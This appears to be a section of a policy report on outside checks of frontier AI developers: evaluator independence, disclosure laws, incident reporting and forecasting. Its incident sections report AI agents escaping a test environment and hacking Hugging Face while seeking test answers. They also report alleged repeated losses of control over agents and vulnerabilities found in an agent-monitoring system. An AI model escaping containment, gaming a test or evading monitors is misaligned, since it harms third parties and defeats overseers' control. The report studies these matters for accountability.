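The harshest recent criticism of METR comes from the blogger Gyges (2026), who argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges was responding to a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to place evaluators inside AI companies. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. However, Anthropic can withdraw METR's access, while a bank can't remove its supervisor. METR noted in November that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

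METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside. One member of the November team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

METR is funded by donations and a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. It accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, but it does accept free tokens from those developers. Gyges regards the tokens as income because they are what the developers sell. They are valuable to METR's research, but METR can't use them to pay salaries, and it could buy access to public models if a developer stopped supplying them. Losing access to developers' internal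 data, which METR couldn't buy, would hurt it much more.

Gyges also traces money to METR from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. It funded the organisation METR grew out of, and later funded a programme at the research institute RAND Corporation that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but concedes that this can't be proved. The same foundation was Epoch AI's main funder at the time of the FrontierMath affair, according to Feedbagel's *Epoch AI criticized for delayed disclosure of OpenAI funding for FrontierMath benchmark*.

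People who think AI safety groups exaggerate have the opposite worry, that METR might make AI look more dangerous to please its supporters. These include Longview Philanthropy and donors advised by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also back groups that want stricter AI policy. Friendship with Anthropic's staff would instead tempt METR to reassure the public.

METR's published findings don't fit either theory well. Its 2025 trial found that AI slowed experienced programmers down, which was awkward for anyone warning of rapid progress. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the evidence but accepted the reassuring conclusion. However, a bias in what METR chooses to study would be harder to see.

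A lack of time and staff seems to be a more serious weakness than METR's friendships or sources of funding. Two and a half people had eleven weeks, about half a year's work for one person, to assess a company with thousands of employees. According to Bot Mutiny, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research had three weeks for an exercise on OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. They found vulnerabilities, and OpenAI says it has patched those affecting systems in use, but METR has not verified this. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal risk report.

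Short reviews also depend heavily on the company's honesty. After reviewing an earlier Anthropic report in 2025, METR said that its practices would not be robust if a developer tried to game the review. The November team had far more data, but Anthropic's staff still produced most of it.

### Pools, legal powers and accredited auditors

Developers could pay for evaluations without paying evaluators directly. Each could contribute to a common fund in proportion to its revenue or computing power, and a public body could use the money to hire and assign evaluators. Gujarat's experience suggests that this would help, particularly if the fund also paid a second team to recheck some of the results. Developers would still have to be barred from choosing who runs the fund, because an industry body controlled by the largest contributors would recreate the conflict of interest indirectly.

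Pooled funding doesn't give anyone the right to enter a company, but the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models, demand access to them and appoint independent experts to help. Developers that refuse can face fines. In the United States, Mowshowitz has suggested that Congress subpoena METR's full report. Legal access would make evaluators less dependent on developers' goodwill, but officials would have to protect valuable trade secrets from rivals and foreign spies. They would also need people able to interpret the data. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said of Anthropic's new terms that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

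The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Brundage founded, wants to make outside audits of frontier developers a normal requirement. It launched in January 2026 and works on standards and policy, leaving the audits to others. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance. The lowest resembles the limited outside testing that developers already allow, and the highest would be strong enough for countries to rely on in a treaty. People now often use the word "audit" for both a quick review of a company's own report and months of work with internal data, and labeling each audit with its level would help readers tell them apart.

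Accreditation would make it easier for customers, insurers and governments to demand a credible audit, and its rules could exclude auditors who hold shares in a client or are negotiating for a job there. But it would not solve the conflict of interest that arises when companies pay their own auditors. The big credit rating agencies had official recognition in the United States long before 2008, and the issuers whose securities they rated still chose and paid them. Strict requirements could also mean that only a few large firms qualify, some of which already earn money by helping companies install AI.

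The remedies would work best for results that a second team can check. Evaluators assigned by a neutral body could soon produce benchmark scores that most people accept, provided they publish the test conditions. Even with full access, evaluators will still have to use judgment to estimate whether AI has doubled the pace of a company's research, so for that question it would be better for two evaluators to examine the same evidence separately and publish both estimates.

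## What do disclosure laws and incident reports reveal?

Outside evaluators can study a developer's internal models only by invitation, but a law can require every large developer to report on them. California and the European Union already have such laws, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The public has learned little from them so far, because many of the reports are confidential and the legal definitions leave out serious incidents. A public incident proves that an AI system was able to do something, but incident counts are much less reliable for estimating how often systems do it.

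### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and has stricter rules for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how they judge whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, meaning it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

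The law doesn't specify how thorough the assessments have to be. According to a California Assembly analysis of the bill, developers only have to explain whether and how they assess and manage these risks.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The ban could therefore apply to a developer that hides a dangerous ability, but not to one that exaggerates its model's skill at office work, which falls under consumer and securities law. The good-faith exception would make it hard to challenge a statement like Anthropic's claim in August that AI had not yet doubled the pace of the company's research.

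New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act requires the same frameworks and launch reports as California's law, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Under the governor's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, so a slow internal inquiry could postpone the deadline.

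The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act's computing threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*). A voluntary code of practice, which Meta declined to sign, sets out how developers can comply. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the main rules for high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software, until December 2027 at the latest, but the delay would not apply to the duties on general-purpose models.

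| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

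For the smallest company that California counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

Federal law could still displace the state laws. In 2025, Congress rejected a ban on state AI regulation, and the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* describes later attempts to revive the idea. President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them. Both states can let developers follow an approved federal standard for incident reports instead of the state's rules, as the law firm Davis Polk notes of New York. States have kept legislating. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as the third state with such a law, and CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports a proposal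 in California for "speed limits" on AI development.

California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, must send the legislature anonymised totals every year from 1 January 2027. These will be the state's first official figures. The individual reports are exempt from public-records requests, so outsiders won't be able to check the totals against them.

### A cyberattack that was too harmless to report

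In July 2026, about 700 AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, for roughly two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports Hugging Face's conclusion that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, and that they reached five customer datasets. Yet Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reports that California said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

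Under SB 53, a developer has to report a loss of control or the theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters) only if it causes death or bodily injury. A developer also has to report harm from a catastrophic risk, but the $1 billion damage threshold is far above what Hugging Face seems to have suffered. The remaining category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

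These rules have the wrong emphasis for estimating capability. What the agents managed to do is important evidence even if the victim was lucky.

SB 53's computing threshold creates another gap. The law encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold but doesn't require them to, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below it.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request may have been sincere, but stricter rules would also bind OpenAI's rivals.

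### Has anyone enforced the ban on false statements?

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has accused OpenAI at least twice of breaking SB 53. The first accusation concerned the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. In September, the group said OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). SB 53 requires large developers to keep the promises in their frameworks, which gives their lawyers a reason to make those promises vaguer.

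The closest thing to a false-statement case is the lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but actually removed safeguards during testing and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

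In its complaint, California says OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both figures count the same kind of event, the public knew of at most about a third of them. The state also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

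No court has tested these allegations, and some of the 80 incidents may have been too trivial to publish. But the larger figure emerged only after the attorney general opened an investigation, not through SB 53's incident reports.

The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted a separate violation for every person OpenAI misled.

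### What one incident proves, and what a count does not

The attack on Hugging Face provides a lower bound on capability. It shows that hundreds of OpenAI's agents, working together without the safeguards in its commercial products, could break into a real company's systems. It doesn't show whether a single agent could do it, whether a commercial product would, or how many similar attempts failed.

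The absence of incident reports is weak evidence that an AI system lacks a capability, because someone has to notice an incident before reporting it. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

A reader also needs the number of uses to calculate a rate. Britain's AI Security Institute reported nine incidents in 43 runs of its hacking test of Claude Mythos 5, or 21%. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 11% to 35%. OpenAI's 80 incidents could have come from a thousand test runs or a billion, which would imply very different rates.

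The number of reports is the product of three quantities:

reports = uses × incidents per use × share of incidents reported

Suppose that a developer's agents become safer while more people use them and its monitoring improves:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 10 million | 25 million |
| Incidents per million runs | 40 | 20 |
| Actual incidents | 400 | 500 |
| Share reported | 25% | 40% |
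| Reports | 100 | 200 |

Reports double although the underlying incident rate has halved. Publishing the number of runs would only partly correct this. Readers could then calculate that reports fell 20%, from 10 to 8 per million runs, but they would still underestimate the improvement because they wouldn't know that the developer was catching a larger share of its incidents.

Developers could estimate the share of incidents their monitoring misses by planting fake ones in their logs. If the monitoring system catches 40 of 100 planted incidents and 200 real ones, the developer can estimate that about 500 real incidents occurred. This estimate will be too low if the fakes are easier to spot than the real incidents, but it is better than the uncorrected count. Without a correction, a developer that monitors its agents closely will look more dangerous than one that barely monitors them.

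### Databases that depend on the news

Voluntary databases have no access to developers' logs. The AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, relies mainly on published news reports, and the OECD's monitor searches news articles automatically. An incident known only inside a company is therefore unlikely to appear in either, while a famous chatbot's mistake may attract dozens of articles.

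Stanford's AI Index, using the AI Incident Database, counted 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. Over roughly the same period, ChatGPT's weekly users tripled from about 100 million to 300 million, so the number of incidents per user may well have fallen. Journalists were also paying more attention to AI, which would have raised the count.

These databases are still useful for learning what kinds of harm have occurred. They are less useful for estimating capability, because they mix cases where AI did something difficult with cases where it failed or where a criminal used it for a simple fraud.

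### Why pilots report their own mistakes

Aviation has a better system for learning about incidents that outsiders would otherwise miss. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood a clearance to approach the airport. A United crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and survived, but the warning never reached TWA. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, set up a confidential reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the reports the following year, and the programme became the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

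NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing the reports. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the FAA usually waives the penalty, though it can still record the violation. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) now receives about 100,000 reports a year, but NASA warns against treating them as a random sample. If pilots report 500 runway errors, at least 500 occurred, and the true number could be much higher. The main obstacle to estimating an error rate is that nobody knows what share of errors pilots report, and that share can change when filing becomes easier or an accident makes crews more careful. The US government already has good data on the number of flights.

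A neutral operator would be the easiest part of ASRS to copy for AI. California's Office of Emergency Services doesn't fully qualify, because it can pass incident reports to other state agencies. Immunity is harder to copy, because a pilot who reports a near miss mainly fears losing a licence, while an AI developer may also fear helping a rival or losing customers, which no regulator can prevent. Broad immunity would also let a company avoid punishment for a reckless test by reporting it promptly. A narrower version could cover only unintended near misses that the developer has not already hidden, as ASRS does for pilots.

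Anonymity would probably work worst. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but there are only a few frontier developers. A report that 700 agents had attacked a platform for sharing models would identify OpenAI to almost anyone in the industry.

### Employees who know more than the report says

Reports from individual employees would be closer to the aviation model, but employees have more to fear from their employer than from a regulator. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees who warn the attorney general, federal authorities or their managers about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

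These protections apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility. An engineer who trains models but has no safety duties can still use California's general whistleblower law to report a violation, but is less protected when warning of a danger that breaks no law. The law's definitions are so narrow that this could easily happen. SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to journalists either. New York's law has no whistleblower protections and lacks the outside audits in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

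### Reports about models that outsiders never see

Outsiders know least about the capabilities of models that developers use only internally. SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. New York will require similar confidential summaries.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what developers should disclose about internally deployed models. They want developers to state, among other things, how far internal models exceed public ones in relevant abilities and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They suggest a report every 90 days, or sooner if the use of the models changes significantly.

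Charnock and colleagues argue that developers have "only weak incentives to mislead" in their reports, because the reports create a written record that regulators can use if a claim turns out to be false. They concede that a developer could understate its models' risks if no outsider can check.

The written record deters a developer only if the truth is likely to come out. Suppose that an honest report would lead to safeguards costing $50 million, and that a misleading one has a 10% chance of discovery. A $1 million fine then adds an expected cost of only $100,000. Honesty would be less expensive only if discovery cost the developer more than $500 million in total. A company that could lose government contracts or be sued by investors might face losses that large, so Charnock and colleagues are probably right about outright lies. Their argument is much weaker when staff word a report cautiously,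 end a test early, or never write a result down.

Confidentiality makes this problem worse in one respect, because only officials see a confidential report and the developer has little reason to make its models look capable when investors won't read it. Under SB 53, developers also submit summaries of assessments they have made, so a developer that makes less thorough assessments may have less to report.

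Voluntary disclosure can become a formality. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face and found that 99.6% had a model card, a document describing the model, and 75.2% had fields about safety. But the safety sections often contained general disclaimers, such as a warning that the model might produce harmful content, without describing any test. More popular models did not have more thorough cards. Penalties should make legally required reports somewhat better, but if a law sets no standard for the assessments, many reports can still comply without being informative.

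*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before passing stricter laws. It also calls for stronger outside assessment and fuller incident reports. One writer has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. The report discloses these moves, which show how small the pool of independent experts is.

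SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no explicit power to inspect a developer's models or test records. Until legislators add that power, officials could compare each confidential summary with the scores the developer publishes when it later releases the model. A large unexplained jump between the two would justify a subpoena. For models that developers never release, someone will have to examine the original test records, at least for a random sample of reports.

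## Can prediction markets, forecasters and expert panels supply a shared estimate?

Prediction markets and forecasting panels let people who can't inspect a developer's records pool what they know, and they reward whoever turns out to be right. No developer controls the resulting estimates. But most forecasts of what AI systems would be able to do by 2025 and 2026 were too low. Someone also has to decide which forecasts were right, and for AI that often means relying on a flawed leaderboard or on the developer itself.

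### How a market turns trades into a probability

Users of the prediction market Polymarket trade shares tied to specific outcomes, as Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues explain in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*. A share typically pays $1 if the outcome happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a share in "Google will have the best AI model on 31 December" costs 60 cents, a trader who thinks the chance is 75% expects to gain 15 cents by buying one, and a trader who thinks it is 50% expects to gain 10 cents by betting against it. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it. The price at which they balance is roughly the traders' collective estimate, weighted by how much money each is willing to risk.

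Forecasting platforms have a good general record. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on four of them. The forecasts were well calibrated overall, meaning that events given a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time. But the researchers found systematic errors in some high-stakes areas, so the overall record doesn't guarantee good forecasts about AI.

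### Why a good scoring rule rewards honesty

In a forecasting contest, participants state probabilities, which the organisers score once the outcomes are known. A common method is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a forecaster believes a new model has a 70% chance of topping a benchmark but is tempted to report 90% because it sounds more impressive.

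| Reported chance | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

For any reported probability r, the expected score is:

0.7 × (1 − r)² + 0.3 × r² = 0.21 + (r − 0.7)²

This is lowest when r is 0.7, so the forecaster does best by reporting their actual belief. Statisticians call a rule with this property proper. Scoring by the difference without squaring it would not be proper. The same forecaster would then expect a score of 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%, and would do best by claiming certainty.

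A proper scoring rule encourages honest forecasts only from people who care about their average score. The table shows that a report of 90% beats one of 70% whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time, so the exaggerator usually looks like the better forecaster on a single question. Over 20 independent questions of this kind, the exaggerator would finish ahead only about 11% of the time, but few pundits make 20 comparable forecasts.

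Exaggerating also costs little. If a contest paid each forecaster $100 minus $100 times their score, reporting 90% would cost $4 on average, and a few new newsletter subscribers could be worth more than that. A contest that rewards only the winner can also encourage exaggeration, because entrants may need extreme forecasts to finish first.

### Small markets and distant payouts

Many AI markets are small. Polymarket Explorer's *Will Mistral AI have the top AI model on December 31* lists 531 traders and a volume of $447,000 for a market that ended in December 2025. Volume overstates the money behind a price, because it counts the same dollar every time someone trades with it.

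A small market is easier to manipulate. A developer trying to raise billions might accept losing $50,000 on bets that made it look like the favourite. If other traders noticed, they could profit by betting against the developer, which would pull the price back. In *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?* (2025), Rasooly and Rozzi randomly moved prices in 817 markets and could still detect the effect 60 days later, though it had faded somewhat. Markets with more traders and more volume were harder to manipulate. No AI developer seems to have been publicly caught trying to manipulate a market.

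Prediction markets on the distant future pay out too late to attract much money. Suppose traders are 90% sure that an event will happen, the market settles in four years, and they could earn 5% a year elsewhere. Unless the platform pays interest, they should pay no more than 0.90 / 1.05⁴, or about 74 cents, for a share that pays $1 if the event happens. Anyone who reads that price as a probability will underestimate the traders' confidence by about 16 percentage points.

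### Bets by people who work at the laboratories

Employees of AI companies know about unreleased models and launch dates, and some seem to have bet on them. The Information's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* reports that in December 2025 a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000. The bettors may have had inside information, or they may have been lucky.

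OpenAI later fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company did not name the person or disclose the trades. According to Wired's headline, repeated in Ben's Bites' *OpenAI fired an employee for insider trading on prediction markets like Polymarket*, the data firm Unusual Whales had flagged 77 suspected insider trades around OpenAI events.

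The largest case involving an AI developer's employee concerned bets on which people Google users had searched for most in 2025, not bets on AI. In May 2026, US prosecutors charged the Google engineer Michele Spagnuolo with fraud and money laundering over the bets. ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information* (2026) reports an alleged profit of $1.2 million. Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court in September to dismiss the charges.

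Prediction markets have courted insiders, arguing that their trades are a useful "signal", according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. If staff at a developer bet on a benchmark result the company was withholding, for example, the price would move towards the truth. But the known AI cases seem to concern launch dates and other company events, which reveal little about what a model can do. Outsiders who keep losing to insiders will also leave the market, as good sellers leave Akerlof's market for lemons. And an employee who plans to bet has a reason to keep the facts secret until the bet is placed.

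The problem may be worse in other markets. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) found that long-shot bets on military events won 52% of the time, which is suspicious because such bets should usually lose.

### Who decides which model is best?

A prediction market's price forecasts how the market will resolve under its own rules. Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026* resolves to whichever company is first on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard when the market checks it, with alphabetical order as the final tiebreaker. The price therefore can't correct for the flattering private tests described in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. A trader who knows that a developer has tuned a model to please Arena voters should bet on that developer, even if a rival's model is more capable.

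Small differences in a market's rules can change its outcome. The Arena publishes scores with and without "style control", which is meant to remove the advantage of long or heavily formatted answers. For the end of December 2025, Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December* lists a market that used the adjusted scores, and Accrue's *Which company has second best AI model end of December* lists one that used the unadjusted scores. The same company could therefore have been best in the first market and second best in the other.

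Other forecasting questions depend on what developers say about themselves. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey that asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk ratings it gives its models during 2025. The median forecaster gave a 40% chance that the rating for persuasion would rise to "high", but OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April, so nobody could score the question.

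FutureSearch (2026) estimated a 31% chance that Google DeepMind would report crossing one of its thresholds for automated AI research by the end of 2027. That estimate depends on what the company chooses to report as well as on what its models can do. FutureSearch gave a 43% chance that OpenAI had met a milestone for an automated research intern, although OpenAI had already announced reaching its goal in September. The main uncertainty was whether the announcement met the question's strict definition.

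The better forecasting questions depend on a measurement that no interested party controls, such as a computer-checked proof or a test run by an outside evaluator. Even these questions can go wrong if the test is full of errors or the evaluator stops running it.

### What forecasters expected in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, held a tournament in 2022 for 169 experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records on earlier questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to what AI then achieved:

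| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |

A forecast of 2.3% for something that happens has a Brier score of about 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. An uninformed forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. One improbable event doesn't prove that a forecast was bad, but all four errors were in the same direction. The errors aren't independent, though, because faster overall progress would have affected every test.

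The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be cheaper than it turned out to be, and overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. Across all 38 questions settled so far, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than extending past trends.

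### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The survey that Epoch AI analysed had 421 participants, mostly recruited through social media and a newsletter about AI. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They forecast the best scores and other figures for the end of 2025:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
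| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasts were much better than those of 2022, though they looked only a year ahead. The largest benchmark error, on Cybench, arose partly because many participants wrongly expected developers to withhold high hacking scores to avoid scrutiny. Participants also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological and similar weapons to "high", which it did. An incentive to underclaim is a poor basis for a forecast without evidence that developers act on it.

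The organisers had their own conflict of interest, because staff of the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, took part in a survey they helped run. The project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains that Eli Lifland, who was in charge of deciding the outcomes, stayed anonymous on the leaderboard. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st of 413.

Forecasts for 2026 were less accurate. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to survey experts, superforecasters and the public roughly monthly for three years. Todd, who joined that August, predicted a best score of 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026. Most panellists predicted lower scores, but AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd's forecast of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, was also well above average, but the best score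 was already 53% a year before the deadline. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it was $100 billion by July.

The panel also fell behind on METR's time horizon, here the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that, in a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. METR's public chart showed 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. It had tested the model in March, so most of the increase that panellists predicted had already happened before the survey opened.

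The median expert in the same survey expected an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2028. If this horizon doubles every seven months, as METR originally found for its 50% measure, it will reach eight hours in early 2027.

Mathematics was the largest surprise. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve one by 2040, equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year. But OpenAI published its computer-checked Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026, less than a year after the panel's first report.

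Todd judges that superforecasters underestimated recent progress most, that the public also did badly, and that experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. The heads of AI companies, who have the clearest motive to exaggerate, were only somewhat too optimistic. Todd had predicted rapid progress and so benefits from this conclusion, but the scores support it for mathematics and programming. The conclusion doesn't extend to the whole economy, since most forecasters correctly expected little effect on output or employment by now.

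Todd gives two reasons for the errors. In early 2025, forecasters couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd's estimates often fell between the old trend and the new one. Todd also treated percentage points on a benchmark as equal steps, although a rise from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Forecasters can correct both mistakes, so adding a fixed amount to every future forecast would be unwise.

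### Asking a panel what the panel will think

Some important questions have no obvious authority to settle them. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament predicted whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. LEAP members instead predict what the panel itself will agree on at a later date, which lets the organisers score vague questions but makes the answers easy to misread.

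The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked panellists what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. Someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 20% of colleagues to call it rapid, and would answer 20% for a scenario they believe has no chance of happening. According to comments under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it first reported such answers as ordinary probabilities, then revised its report and launch post after critics objected. *A major flaw* (2025) argues that even the "slow" scenario described something close to general intelligence, which left no suitable answer for anyone who expected less.

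Forecasters can also have a stake in the question. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, and its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected to the institute's summary of superforecasters' views on when AI would beat them, saying that the full report gave a very different account.

AI systems may soon make good forecasts much cheaper. In a summer 2026 contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by only 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). In mid-2025 the gap was about 20 points. Alexander expects general models such as ChatGPT and Claude to match top human forecasters by the end of 2026 (*The AI Forecasting Agenda*, 2026). Cheap forecasts would let people ask hundreds of narrow questions about AI instead of a single vague one,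 but someone would still have to write good resolution criteria.

### Reports by international panels

Expert panels can also assess existing evidence without making forecasts. The best-known example is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in Britain and which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. The first full edition, published in January 2025, had an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. The advisers commented on drafts, but the independent experts who wrote the report had the final say.

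The United Nations has a separate scientific panel with 40 members, who must disclose conflicts of interest. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years, with at most two from any one country or institution. These rules give poorer countries more influence than they have over most AI research. But the United States, home to most of the leading developers, voted against the appointments in February 2026, so not all sides trusted the panel from the start. Its mandate also excludes military AI.

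Both bodies struggle to keep up with AI progress. Work on the first safety report ended on 5 December 2024. OpenAI announced o3 fifteen days later, and Bengio had to add a note about its results before publication. The team issued two shorter updates in autumn 2025 because a yearly report was too slow. The second full edition appeared in February 2026, before Mythos and the wave of new mathematics. The UN panel is required to produce only one summary report a year.

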